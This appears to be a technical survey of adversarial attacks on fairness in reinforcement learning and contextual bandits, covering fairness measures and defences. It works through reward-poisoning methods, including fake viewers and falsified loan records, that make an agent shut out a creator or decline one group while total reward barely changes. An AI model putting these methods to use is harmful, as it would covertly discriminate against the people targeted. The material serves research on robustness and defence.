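# Adversarial attacks on fairness in reinforcement learning, and defences against them

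## How unequal treatment by a learning agent is defined and measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts toward actions that score well. Many such programs divide something scarce among people. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) collects examples such as video recommendation, wireless scheduling, traffic lights and assigning work in mixed teams of humans and robots.

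An adversarial attack on fairness is deliberate interference that makes a learning agent treat some people worse than it otherwise would. The attacker may fake the scores the agent learns from, falsify the information it acts on, or tamper with the human ratings its developers use to train it. Total performance may barely change, and an operator who monitors only that will then miss the harm. Whether an attack has worked therefore depends on how unequal treatment is defined, and researchers use several conflicting definitions.

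### Agents, policies and rewards

*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a short-video platform that picks one creator's clip for each arriving viewer. The program that picks the clip is the agent, choosing a creator is an action, and the minutes the viewer then spends watching are the reward. The agent's policy specifies which action it takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. For sports fans, for example, it might choose creator A 70% of the time and creator B 30%. An entity is anyone or anything that the agent treats better or worse through its choices. Here the entities are the creators; in other systems they are road users, network devices or groups of people.

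In the simplest version of the problem, a choice brings a reward and leaves later situations as they were. Researchers call this a bandit, after the slot machine, and call each option an arm. The bandit is contextual if the agent sees a description of the situation first, such as the viewer's profile. Each creator $k$ then has a true average reward $f_k(x)$ with viewers of type $x$. The agent does not know it and can learn it only by showing $k$ to such viewers. The usual score for a learner is its regret, the reward it loses over $T$ rounds compared with always making the best choice:

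$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_k f_k(x_t) - f_{\pi_t}(x_t)\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_t$ is the creator chosen in round $t$. If A holds sports fans for 4 minutes on average and B for 3, each showing of B to a sports fan adds one minute of regret. If both hold them for 4 minutes, the agent can show A every time and never show B, and its regret is zero. Regret measures the platform's loss, so it cannot register how the platform spreads its favours among creators who are equally good.

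On a real platform, each choice also affects later situations. Reuel and Ma describe a video site whose algorithm gives minority creators too little exposure. Those creators leave, the content grows more uniform, and viewers end up less satisfied. The standard model for such cases is the Markov decision process, which consists of states (who is watching, which creators are still active), actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, rewards, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise its return, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$. The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on.

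The platform's return differs from a creator's because the platform benefits from minutes of viewing, while a creator benefits from appearing on screens. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) uses two separate reward functions for this reason. In its lending example, the bank gains from repayments and the applicants gain from getting loans. In the formulas below, $x_i$ is what entity $i$ receives under a policy, in whatever unit matters to it.

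### Merit-based fairness

One family of definitions asks whether the agent has a good reason for each preference it shows. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, brought this idea to bandits: a learner must never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still unsure which is which. Merit here means true expected reward. Zhang and Wang's version requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all rounds $t$, all contexts $x$ and all pairs of creators $i$ and $j$,

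$$p_t(i \mid x) > p_t(j \mid x) \quad \text{only if} \quad f_i(x) > f_j(x)$$

where $p_t(i \mid x)$ is the probability of showing creator $i$. The rule of Joseph and colleagues covers the contexts that actually turn up. Zhang and Wang's covers every possible context at once, which protects a creator even with a kind of viewer who rarely visits.

The rule constrains the agent while it is learning. Suppose that after ten showings each, A averages 4.2 minutes and B 3.9. An agent that maximises only reward would start to show A more often. A fair agent has to show A and B with equal probability until the evidence establishes which is better, because the difference may be due to chance. Joseph and colleagues proved that this requirement always slows learning, even though the best policy, once known, satisfies the rule automatically.

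When choices shape the future, immediate reward is the wrong yardstick. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it would forbid any policy that gives up something now for a larger gain later. They put the Q-value in its place:

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s) \ge \pi(a' \mid s)$$

Suppose showing A brings 4 minutes now and leads to a state worth 10, while showing B brings 3 minutes now but keeps a promising newcomer on the platform and leads to a state worth 12. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-values are $4 + 9 = 13$ for A and $3 + 10.8 = 13.8$ for B. The agent must not favour B if fairness is judged by immediate reward, but must not favour A if it is judged by long-term reward.

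Exact fairness of this kind can require learning time exponential in the number of states, so Jabbari and colleagues also define two looser forms. Approximate-choice fairness lets the probability of choosing a worse action exceed that of choosing a better one by at most a small amount $\alpha$. Approximate-action fairness lets the agent favour the worse action unless the gap in Q-values exceeds $\alpha$.

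Merit-based fairness forbids favouring the worse option but does not require favouring the better one, a weakness its proposers concede. An agent could always choose group A when A is better, yet choose between the groups with equal probability when B is better. This would satisfy the definition, but group B would still have grounds for complaint.

### Measures of evenness

Other measures set merit aside and look at how the results fall. The most common in networking comes from Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*. For $n$ entities,

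$$\text{Jain}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The index is 1 when all recipients get the same return and $1/n$ when one of the $n$ recipients gets everything. For example, suppose three creators receive returns of (10, 10, 10) under one policy and (20, 8, 2) under another. Both total 30, but the index is $900/(3 \times 300) = 1$ for the first policy and $900/(3 \times 468)$, or about 0.64, for the second.

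The 1984 report gives two results that help interpret the index. If a policy divides the whole amount equally among $k$ of the $n$ entities and gives the rest nothing, the index is $k/n$, so splitting 20 dollars equally among 10 of 100 people scores 0.10. If nobody receives more than $K$ times what anyone else does, the index is at least $4K/(K+1)^2$. For $K=3$ this minimum is 0.75, so a policy can score 0.75, which may look fair, while giving some creators three times the exposure of others.

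Jain and colleagues deliberately did not specify which quantity should be equal. In their model of a network whose users share one path, every user has the same response time whatever limit each sets on unacknowledged packets, so the index for response time is always 1. The index for throughput falls as those limits diverge. The index also applies when users have unequal entitlements. If one customer pays twice as much as another, each customer's allocation is divided by their payment before the index is computed. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) notes that engineers still use the index to balance loads and tune congestion control.

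Jain's index does not depend on the amount available, so it cannot serve alone as a goal for an agent: a policy that gives everyone nearly nothing scores 1. A welfare function combines evenness and amount in a single number. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the generalised Gini welfare function,

$$\text{GGF}_w(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

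where $x^{\uparrow}$ is the list of returns sorted from smallest to largest. The worst-off entity, whoever it is, gets the largest weight. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the returns (10, 10, 10) score 10 and (20, 8, 2) score $1 + 2.67 + 3.33 = 7$. Strictly falling weights guarantee the Pigou–Dalton principle, an old requirement in welfare economics: moving some return from a better-off entity to a worse-off one, by less than the difference between them, must raise the score.

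Two familiar goals are limiting cases of this function. As all the weights approach $1/n$, it becomes the plain average, which ranks policies exactly as the total does, so an agent may sacrifice some users to raise the total. As $w_1$ approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0, it becomes max-min fairness, in which only the worst-off entity counts. A drawback of pure max-min is that it gives no credit for gains to everyone else, even when those gains do not harm the worst-off.

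The last measure compares groups. For a classifier, a program that sorts cases into favourable and unfavourable, the demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable outcomes. Satija and colleagues carry it over to reinforcement learning as a gap between average returns, which a fair policy must keep within a margin $\epsilon$:

$$\left|\bar{x}_G - \bar{x}_H\right| \le \epsilon$$

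*Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to individual agents that differ only in a protected attribute, such as human-driven and self-driving cars. It adds a counterfactual version, which tests whether an agent's expected reward would change if its attribute flipped, and a conditional version, which compares only agents that share some legitimate characteristic. Its summary score for parity adds up the signed differences over matched pairs, so a loss of 5 in one pair cancels a gain of 5 in another, and a score of zero is weak evidence of fairness.

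### Where the measures disagree

The table applies these measures to four possible outcomes for creators A, B and C. In the last column, A is one group, and B and C together are the other.

| Returns of A, B, C | Total | Jain's index | Gini welfare (weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | Worst-off | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20, 8, 2 | 30 | 0.64 | 7 | 2 | 15 |
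| 40, 16, 12 | 68 | 0.77 | 18 | 12 | 26 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 1.00 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Every creator is better off in the third row than in the first. Gini welfare and max-min rank the third row higher, but Jain's index and the parity gap rank it lower. The latter two also rate the fourth row, where everyone has lost half, as highly as the first. The parity gap can thus reward levelling down, and Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can do this. In their grid-world example, one group moves reliably and the other erratically, and the fair policy closes the gap by sending the reliable group on a longer route.

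Merit and evenness can conflict. Suppose creators care about watch time, and A holds viewers for 4 minutes per showing while B holds them for 2. To give both the same watch time, the platform has to show B twice as often as A, which merit-based fairness forbids. Conversely, a platform that shows only A fully satisfies the merit rule but gets the lowest possible Jain's index.

The merit rule also conflicts with compensating for past bad luck. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses policies that track the rewards each party has received and adjust to past inequities. If B is as good as A but has by chance been shown less often, such a policy can favour B for a while. The merit rule forbids this because B's merit is no higher than A's.

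Group averages can hide differences between individuals. If one group's two members receive 20 and 0 while the other's receive 10 and 10, both groups average 10 and the parity gap is zero. Conversely, Joseph and colleagues note that a lender that follows their rule and treats every applicant on merit may still make fewer loans to a population that is less creditworthy on average.

Averages over time raise a similar problem. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer compute welfare from expected returns. A platform that drew lots once a year and gave the winner all 30 units would have expected returns of (10, 10, 10) and a perfect score, even though two of the three creators would get nothing each year.

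The number of entities matters most when measuring the effect of an attack. If 1,000 creators receive equal returns and an adversary drives one creator's return to zero, Jain's index falls only from 1 to 0.999. If the creators form two groups of 500, the average return of the victim's group falls by 0.2%. The worst-off creator's return, however, falls to zero, and the agent has broken the merit rule if the victim was as good as the rest. With this many creators, an experiment that reports only Jain's index or a parity gap would show almost no effect from an attack on one of them.

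No measure is best on all these counts. Reuel and Ma found that the field's definitions are highly inconsistent and that some are mutually exclusive. They also found no structured way to choose among them, so choices are often arbitrary. A result about an attack or a defence therefore holds for the measure used in that study, and extending it to another measure requires a separate argument.

### From classifiers to learning agents

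The study of attacks on fairness began with classifiers. In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) poisoned training data to widen the gap between groups. They knew of only one earlier attempt, by Solans, Biggio and Castillo the same year. In their anchoring attack, the adversary picks a real person in the data and adds similar false records from the same group but with the opposite label. The false records give favourable labels to the advantaged group and unfavourable ones to the disadvantaged group, which shifts the classifier's dividing line accordingly. Their influence attack adjusts the false records step by step to strengthen the statistical link between group and decision.

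Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on three datasets, covering credit, repeat offending and drug use, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They also tested an older attack designed to reduce accuracy, which did so very effectively but had little effect on fairness. At least for classifiers, then, a system's ability to withstand attacks on its performance is poor evidence about its fairness.

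These experiments cannot show what happens to a policy, because a classifier makes one decision per case and does not act on a changing world. Four years later, Reuel and Ma listed "bias-inducing adversarial attacks" among the open problems of reinforcement learning. They discuss the problem in two sentences, without citing any work.

### What an adversary can touch, and what it wants

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do, when, with what knowledge and for what purpose. Learning agents have more points of entry than classifiers.

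| What the adversary touches | On the video platform | When | What it needs to know | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards (reward poisoning) | Fake or suppressed watch time, clicks and ratings | Training, or at any time if the agent keeps learning in use | Which creator each viewer saw; for precise attacks, the learning algorithm too | Gain for its own creator, or harm to a rival |
| Observations (observation attack) | False viewer profiles or session data | Use; the policy itself stays the same | The policy, or enough of its answers to imitate it | Harm to a victim, or general unfairness |
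| Other participants | Sham viewers or creators who act or report falsely | Training or use | How the agent responds to behaviour and reports | Gain for itself, or harm to a rival |
| Feedback data (preference poisoning) | False human judgements about which recommendation is better | Training | How developers collect the judgements, and access to a share of them | Bias for or against a group |

Zhang and Wang describe sellers, advertisers and creators who could gain from an attack by inflating the signals that decide future exposure. Mehrabi and colleagues mention applicants who would profit from biased credit decisions, and adversaries who want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair. Adversaries of this second kind want a large measured gap, no matter who is harmed. An adversary with a more specific aim may have a target policy, which is a particular behaviour it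 wants the agent to adopt.

For attacks on rewards, researchers usually limit the adversary by a corruption budget $C$, the total size of the changes it may make. If the agent sees $\tilde r_t = r_t + c_t$ in place of the true reward $r_t$, then in the simplest form

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |c_t| \le C$$

On the video platform, an adversary with a budget of 100 minutes can change 100 showings by one minute each, or ten showings by ten minutes each. The size of $C$ matters relative to $T$. If the budget stays nearly constant while the platform serves millions of viewers, it becomes a vanishing share of the data, and Zhang and Wang show that even this can be enough to make a fair bandit treat equals differently.

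Training and use are less separate than the table suggests. A bandit algorithm on a live platform learns while in use, and the creators it passes over during learning lose real exposure. For this reason, Jabbari and colleagues apply their rule to the learning process itself. They give the example of job applicants whom a firm rejects while its algorithm is still learning.

### Bias without an adversary

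Agents can treat people unequally even when nobody attacks them. An agent that maximises a total may leave a few users worse off. An agent that relies on early estimates turns statistical noise into differences in exposure. Feedback loops can then enlarge a small initial difference. In Satija and colleagues' admissions example, a college that keeps admitting one group encourages that group to apply more and the other to apply less.

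An unfair policy is thus no proof of an attack. To isolate the adversary's contribution, an experimenter has to train the same agent in the same environment twice, once with the interference and once without, and compare the two under a fixed measure of unfairness $U$:

$$\Delta = U(\pi_{\text{attacked}}) - U(\pi_{\text{clean}})$$

If Jain's index is 0.70 without an attack and 0.64 under attack, the attack accounts for 0.06 of the 0.36 shortfall from 1. Both figures need to be averaged over many runs, because the index varies by chance from run to run.

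The length of the runs also matters. If false ratings drive creator B off the platform in the first month, B's exposure stays at zero after the ratings return to normal, and an audit that begins in the second month will show that B left but not the tampering that caused it. Researchers can rerun the first month without the attacker in a simulation, but the operator of a live platform has no attack-free run for comparison.

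## Corrupted rewards that make a fair bandit treat equals unequally

A bandit that follows the merit rule may favour one creator over another only when it has evidence that the favoured one is better. Its evidence is the rewards it observes, and on a live platform outsiders can fake some of those. Zhang and Wang showed that an adversary who tampers briefly at the start can make a learner built to be fair permanently shut a creator out of an audience, even though that creator serves the audience as well as its rival does. The attack need not reduce the platform's total reward.

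### How a fair learner decides whom it may favour

Every estimate of an arm's reward contains some error. Joseph and colleagues account for this with confidence intervals, which are wide enough to contain each arm's true average with high probability. Their learner must choose two arms equally often while the arms' intervals overlap. Zhang and Wang instead use a comparison threshold $\epsilon$ and count two arms as linked if their estimates differ by at most $\epsilon$.

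The learner links arms whose estimates are too close to tell apart and treats all the arms connected by these links as one chain. It then picks at random, with equal probabilities, from the chain that contains the highest estimate. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.06 and the estimates for creators A, B and C are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. A and C are far enough apart to distinguish, but B is too close to either. Dropping only C would favour B over C without enough evidence, and dropping both B and C would favour A over B without enough evidence. The learner therefore keeps all three, and each gets a third of the showings. A fourth creator with an estimate of 0.40 is 0.10 below its nearest neighbour, so it falls outside the chain and gets no showings.

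The proof that this is fair takes one line. Suppose every estimate $\hat f$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the truth. If arm $i$ is in the top chain and arm $j$ is outside it, their estimates differ by more than $\epsilon$, so

$$f_i(x) - f_j(x) \;\ge\; \hat f_i(x) - \hat f_j(x) - \frac{\epsilon}{2} - \frac{\epsilon}{2} \;>\; 0$$

and the favoured arm really is better.

Zhang and Wang build two learners on this idea. The linear learner models a creator's reward as a weighted sum of the viewer's characteristics. It first chooses creators at random for a short period, whose length is proportional to $\log T$, and uses the results to compute an initial estimate that it never revises. For each later viewer, it uses this estimate to screen out creators who look clearly worse. It then compares the rest using all the data so far, with a threshold that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log T / t}$.

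The smooth learner assumes only that rewards vary smoothly from one viewer profile to the next. It divides the space of profiles into small cells, keeps a list of active creators for each cell, and works in epochs of increasing length. During the first epoch it shows all creators equally. Before each later epoch it estimates rewards using only the previous epoch's data, applies the chaining rule in each cell, and permanently removes any creator outside the top chain from that cell's list. The learner of Joseph and colleagues also removes arms permanently, which is sensible when the data are uncorrupted, since further trials of an inferior arm only waste showings.

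### What the adversary can do, and when unfairness counts as persistent

In Zhang and Wang's model, the learner observes $\tilde y_t = f_{\pi_t}(x_t) + c_t + \eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is random noise and the adversary's changes $c_t$ must stay within the corruption budget $C$. The adversary knows every true reward function and sees the viewer and the chosen creator before it sets $c_t$, so it can save its budget for the rounds in which its victim appears. Few real attackers know this much, and Zhang and Wang treat the model as a worst case.

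They also needed a definition that separates lasting damage from an occasional mistake. A learner is persistently unfair if there are positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that, in every round after some early time $N$, with probability at least $c_2$, some pair of arms satisfies

$$f_i(x_t) \ge f_j(x_t) \quad \text{and} \quad p_t(i \mid x_t) < p_t(j \mid x_t) - c_1$$

In words, an arm that is at least as good as another gets a noticeably smaller chance of selection. The constant $c_1$ excludes trivial differences in probability, and $c_2$ excludes violations that hardly ever happen. The time $N$ may grow no faster than a power of $\log T$, so the violations must begin early and continue to the end.

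### Two creators of equal merit

In a simplified example without noise, creators A and B each have a true reward of 0.6 per showing. The platform shows each of them $n = 100$ times, compares their average rewards, and drops the creator with the lower average if the gap exceeds $1/\sqrt{n} = 0.10$.

An adversary lowers 50 of B's 100 rewards by 0.3 each, a total change of $C = 15$. B's average falls to 0.45, which is 0.15 below A's, and the platform drops B. The next 10,000 viewers all see A, whereas a fair platform would have shown B to about 5,000 of them. The platform's regret is $10{,}000 \times (0.6 - 0.6) = 0$ because A and B have the same true mean reward.

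The adversary needs to remove less reward when it attacks early, while the learner has few observations. To push the gap past the threshold, it must remove a total of just over $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$. That is a little over 10 if the comparison comes after 100 showings each, and a little over 100 if it comes after 10,000.

The gap would also shrink if B stayed on the platform and the tampering stopped. The missing 15 units would be spread over more showings, making the gap $15/n$, which would no longer exceed the threshold at $n = 225$. Another 125 untampered showings of each creator would therefore have cleared B, but the platform has already dropped it.

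The adversary does not need access to the platform's records. If 25 of B's first 100 viewers are fakes who leave at once, each giving a reward of zero, B's total reward falls by $25 \times 0.6 = 15$ units and its average falls to the same 0.45.

### The covert attack

Zhang and Wang's covert theorem extends this to the smooth learner with two arms. It applies when both arms are equally good throughout a region of viewer profiles that contains a solid ball. For large enough $T$, an adversary whose budget grows no faster than some power of $\log T$ can then, with probability close to 1, make the number of unfair rounds grow in proportion to $T$. The upper bound on regret keeps the same order as without an attack.

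In the proof, the adversary chooses a smooth function $\psi$ that equals a constant $a$ in an inner part of the ball and falls to zero before the ball's edge. During the first epoch, the adversary subtracts $\psi(x)$ from the reward whenever the learner shows B to a viewer $x$. It does nothing after that epoch.

The learner then receives the same data it would if B's true reward were $f_B - \psi$. This false reward function is also smooth, so the learner's method estimates it accurately and estimates B to be worse than A by about $a$ in the inner region. The first threshold shrinks as $T$ grows, so any fixed $a$ exceeds it once $T is large enough. The learner then removes B from the list in every cell of the inner region, and viewers there see A with probability 1 from then on. Later epochs use fresh data, so the false rewards soon stop affecting the estimates, but B stays off those lists.

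Much of the proof concerns regret. Inside the ball either arm is optimal, so the wrong preference adds no regret. Outside it, corrupted rewards could still distort the learner's estimates, because it estimates the reward for one viewer from the rewards of similar viewers, some of whom may lie in the corrupted region. Zhang and Wang show that for large $T$ the neighbourhoods used for estimation become too small to extend into that region. Both arms are also still shown often enough outside the ball for their estimates to be accurate.

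The covert theorem applies only when arms share an optimal region. Smooth reward functions can be equal over part of the audience and differ elsewhere, but linear functions that are equal over a solid region are equal everywhere. Zhang and Wang's linear model also requires every arm to be the clear best for some viewers, which rules out identical arms, so the theorem has no linear counterpart. Exact ties are probably rare on real platforms, but near-ties would be almost as useful to an attacker. If B were better than A by 0.001, dropping B would break the merit rule and reduce the platform's total reward by only 10 units over 10,000 viewers.

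The budget also deserves a closer look, since "polylogarithmic" can still mean large. The proof bounds it by a constant times

$$(\log T)^{(2\beta + d)/(\beta' - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of viewer characteristics, $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the rewards, and $\beta'$, which is at most $\beta$, describes how quickly an arm falls behind outside the region where it is best. With $d = 2$ and $\beta = \beta' = 2$, the exponent is 6. For a million rounds, $(\log T)^6$ is about 7 million, more than the number of rounds. For a trillion rounds it is about 0.04% of $T$. The constant could shift these figures considerably, but the theorem clearly describes the long run. It does not establish that an attack as cheap as the one in the two-creator example would work against the smooth learner on a platform of ordinary size.

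### An attack that ruins fairness and regret together

Zhang and Wang's other attack theorem covers both learners and does not require a tie. The adversary picks a creator who is clearly the best for some part of the audience and subtracts a large constant from each of that creator's rewards during the initial random period. The creator then looks worse than every other creator for every viewer. The linear learner never revises its initial estimate, so it screens out the creator in every later round. The smooth learner removes the creator from every list.

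The platform now loses reward whenever a viewer arrives for whom the missing creator was best. If such viewers make up a share $p$ of the audience and the creator's lead is at least $h$, regret grows by at least about $hp$ per round. With $h = 0.2$ and $p = 0.1$, the platform loses at least about 20,000 units of reward over a million viewers. Each round with such a viewer is also unfair, because the best creator cannot be selected. The attack budget is proportional to $\log T$ for the linear learner and polylogarithmic in $T$ for the smooth one.

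In the two-creator example, suppose B is worth 0.7 and A still 0.6. The adversary can lower 50 of B's first 100 rewards by 0.5 each, a total reduction of 25, which again brings B's average to 0.45. The platform drops B and loses 0.1 on each later viewer, or 1,000 units over the next 10,000 viewers. An operator might eventually notice a shortfall of that size, but there is no shortfall when A and B are equally good.

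The adversary needs less knowledge for this attack than the model assumes it has. It must know roughly how large rewards can be and which creator is best for some audience, whereas for the covert attack it must find a region where two creators tie. If expected rewards range up to 1, the attack in the proof subtracts 6 from every one of the victim's rewards, which is possible because the budget limits the total change and not the size of any single change. A platform that records only clicks, as 0 or 1, could never receive such values. A smaller shift would be enough if it outweighed the creator's lead and the threshold, as in the example.

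### How earlier attacks on bandits differ

Researchers studied attacks on ordinary bandits for years before anyone asked how such attacks affect fairness. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) attacked two standard algorithms, $\epsilon$-greedy and UCB (upper confidence bound). $\epsilon$-greedy usually picks the arm with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. UCB adds a bonus to the average of arms it has tried less often, then picks the arm with the highest total. The attacker chooses a target arm that is worse than the best one. Whenever the learner picks a different arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average safely below the target's. The attacker does not know the true averages, so it estimates them from the genuine rewards it intercepts.

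The learner ends up choosing the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while the total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows only with $\log T$. The total grows this slowly because the attacker lowers the rewards of the other arms, which the learner rarely chooses once the attack succeeds. Raising the target's reward instead would require a change in almost every round.

Liu and Shroff (2019) showed in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker does not need to know which algorithm the learner uses. Their attack works on any learner whose regret grows logarithmically, because such a learner will settle on the target arm if false rewards make that arm look best. They also studied an attacker who edits a stored log before the learner's next update. In 1,000 simulated trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds each, they always found edits that would make the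 learner pick the worst arm next with at least 95% probability. The edits amounted to less than 10% of the original rewards for $\epsilon$-greedy and less than 2% for UCB.

Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, extended these attacks to bandits that see a description of each user. One of their attacks leaves the rewards unchanged and scales up the numbers describing the user whenever the learner is about to choose an arm outside the target set. The reward then looks low for a user with that description, so the learner lowers its estimate of the arm. They also consider an attacker who can alter only one user's data, for example by infecting that person's computer and changing the browsing history. This comes close to an attack on equal treatment, but Garcelon and colleagues measure success by how often the learner picks a target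 arm for that user and do not compare the user's treatment with anyone else's.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced the total reward corruption needed to attack UCB to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) covers learners designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily over time. It proves that an attacker can steer any such learner with low regret to a chosen arm, using total corruption that becomes negligible relative to $T$ as $T$ grows.

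Jun and colleagues, like Liu and Shroff, assume that the target arm is worse than the best arm. A successful attack therefore always causes regret, about $\Delta T$ over $T$ rounds if the target is worse by $\Delta$. If $\Delta = 0$, the attack would cause no regret, and it would do harm only if the learner were required to treat equal arms equally. An ordinary bandit algorithm has no such requirement and can ignore one of two equal arms.

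The attacks also differ in how long the adversary must keep corrupting rewards. UCB and $\epsilon$-greedy keep retrying neglected arms, so the adversary must corrupt the rewards from those trials too. Zhang and Wang's learners remove arms permanently, so the adversary can stop after the initial period.

Most of this work assumes an attacker who can alter genuine feedback. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) argues that this is infeasible on real recommendation platforms, where attackers instead add interactions from fake users. In its model, the attacker can submit false feedback about any arm, including arms the learner did not just choose, but each false report must stay within plausible bounds. Zhang and Wang did not prove their theorems for this kind of attacker. The example with 25 fake viewers suggests that such an attacker could cause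 the same sort of exclusion, though a real one would also have to submit its false feedback before the platform makes its comparison.

### Why a fairness rule alone gives no protection

The fairness proof assumes that every estimate is within half a threshold of the true value, and the proof by Joseph and colleagues assumes that every confidence interval contains the true average. Both assumptions hold with high probability when random noise is the only source of error, but the thresholds and intervals don't allow for any other source. In the two-creator example, the rule could tolerate an error of at most 0.05 in each estimate, and the adversary moved B's average by 0.15.

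The platform in that example followed its rule exactly when it acted on an observed gap larger than the threshold. An auditor who repeated the comparison with the platform's own log would get the same result, because the log contains the false rewards. The merit rule limits how a learner may use its evidence but provides no way to check whether that evidence is genuine.

Removing the fairness mechanism would not stop the attacks either. Hu, Kallus and Mao designed an algorithm in 2022 purely to keep regret low. Zhang and Wang show that, with two arms, this algorithm satisfies the merit rule on uncorrupted data but is also vulnerable to both attacks. Their defence keeps the rule and widens the comparison threshold to allow for a given amount of tampering.

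## Steering a sequential policy toward a biased target

The covert bandit attack worked by corrupting the learner's estimate of one arm. In a Markov decision process, an adversary can change either the reward for an action or the state it leads to. The adversary must also account for more, because a change in one state alters the value of every state that leads to it.

The attacker in this work usually has a target policy, $\pi^\dagger$. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) allow a partial target, where the attacker specifies the actions it wants in some states and is indifferent about the rest. For example, the attacker could specify only that the policy should decline applicants from group B.

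### A lender that learns to decline one group

Suppose a lender's agent decides on one applicant at a time. Approving an applicant earns 1 on average, regardless of group. Declining earns 0.8, because the lender can invest the money elsewhere. The decision does not affect who applies next, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the future is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ either way. The Q-values are therefore 10 for approving and 9.8 for declining.

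An attacker wants the agent to prefer declining group B applicants by a margin of 0.1. Approving them currently earns 0.2 more than declining them, so the attacker needs to shift the reward by 0.3 per decision. False records of missed payments could do this by lowering the observed reward for approving a B applicant from 1 to 0.7.

If group B makes up 5% of applicants, the lender's average true reward falls only from 1 to $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.99$. Group B's approval rate falls from 100% to zero, which raises the demographic parity gap from 0 to 1, its maximum. An operator who watches only average reward could mistake the 1% loss for ordinary variation. The loss may also shrink over time. If half of group B stops applying, B's share of applicants drops to about 2.6% and the average reward rises to about 0.995.

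The attacker can create the same shift by raising the reward for refusing but, as with bandits, this requires a much larger total change to the rewards. Suppose the agent picks an action at random 10% of the time, so that it still approves 5% of B applicants after the attack succeeds. Over a million applicants, 50,000 of them from group B, penalising approvals means changing about 2,500 rewards by 0.3 each, a total of 750, while rewarding refusals means changing about 47,500 by the same amount, a total of 14,250.

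### Finding the smallest change

In larger problems the attacker cannot read the answer off two Q-values. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem. If $R$ is the true reward function and $\rho(\pi, \hat R)$ is the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$ under false rewards $\hat R$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat R}\; \lVert \hat R - R \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi^\dagger, \hat R) \ge \rho(\pi, \hat R) + \epsilon \;\; \text{for every other policy } \pi$$

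The choice of $p$ determines how the changes are combined. With $p = 1$, the attacker minimises their total, which is 0.3 for the lender. With $p = \infty$, it minimises the largest single change, which is 0.15 because it can lower one reward and raise the other by that amount.

The constraint looks unmanageable, because 20 states with two actions each allow more than a million policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to compare the target only with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. Here there are 20 of those. They also show that the attacker can always succeed by lowering the reward for each non-target action $a$ in state $s$ by

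$$\left[\frac{\rho^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} - \rho^{\pi^\dagger} + \epsilon}{\mu(s)}\right]^+$$

where $\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}$ is the neighbour that takes $a$ in $s$, $\mu(s)$ is the share of time the neighbour spends in $s$, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. For the lender, approving group B instead of declining it raises the average by 0.01. A margin of 0.1 on 5% of decisions is a margin of 0.005 overall. The formula gives $(0.01 + 0.005)/0.05 = 0.3$, as before.

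A solution always exists when the attacker changes rewards. Changing transitions, meaning where actions lead, is harder and sometimes impossible. It is impossible in the lender example because approving gives a reward of 1, the highest available, in every state. No rearrangement of future applicants can make a policy that sometimes accepts 0.8 earn more than one that always approves. In other settings, transitions are more natural to attack. Rakhsha and colleagues mention stock management, where supply and demand determine the next state, and conversational agents, whose state is the conversation so far. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), a longer version of the work, considers an attacker who can manipulate both rewards and transitions.

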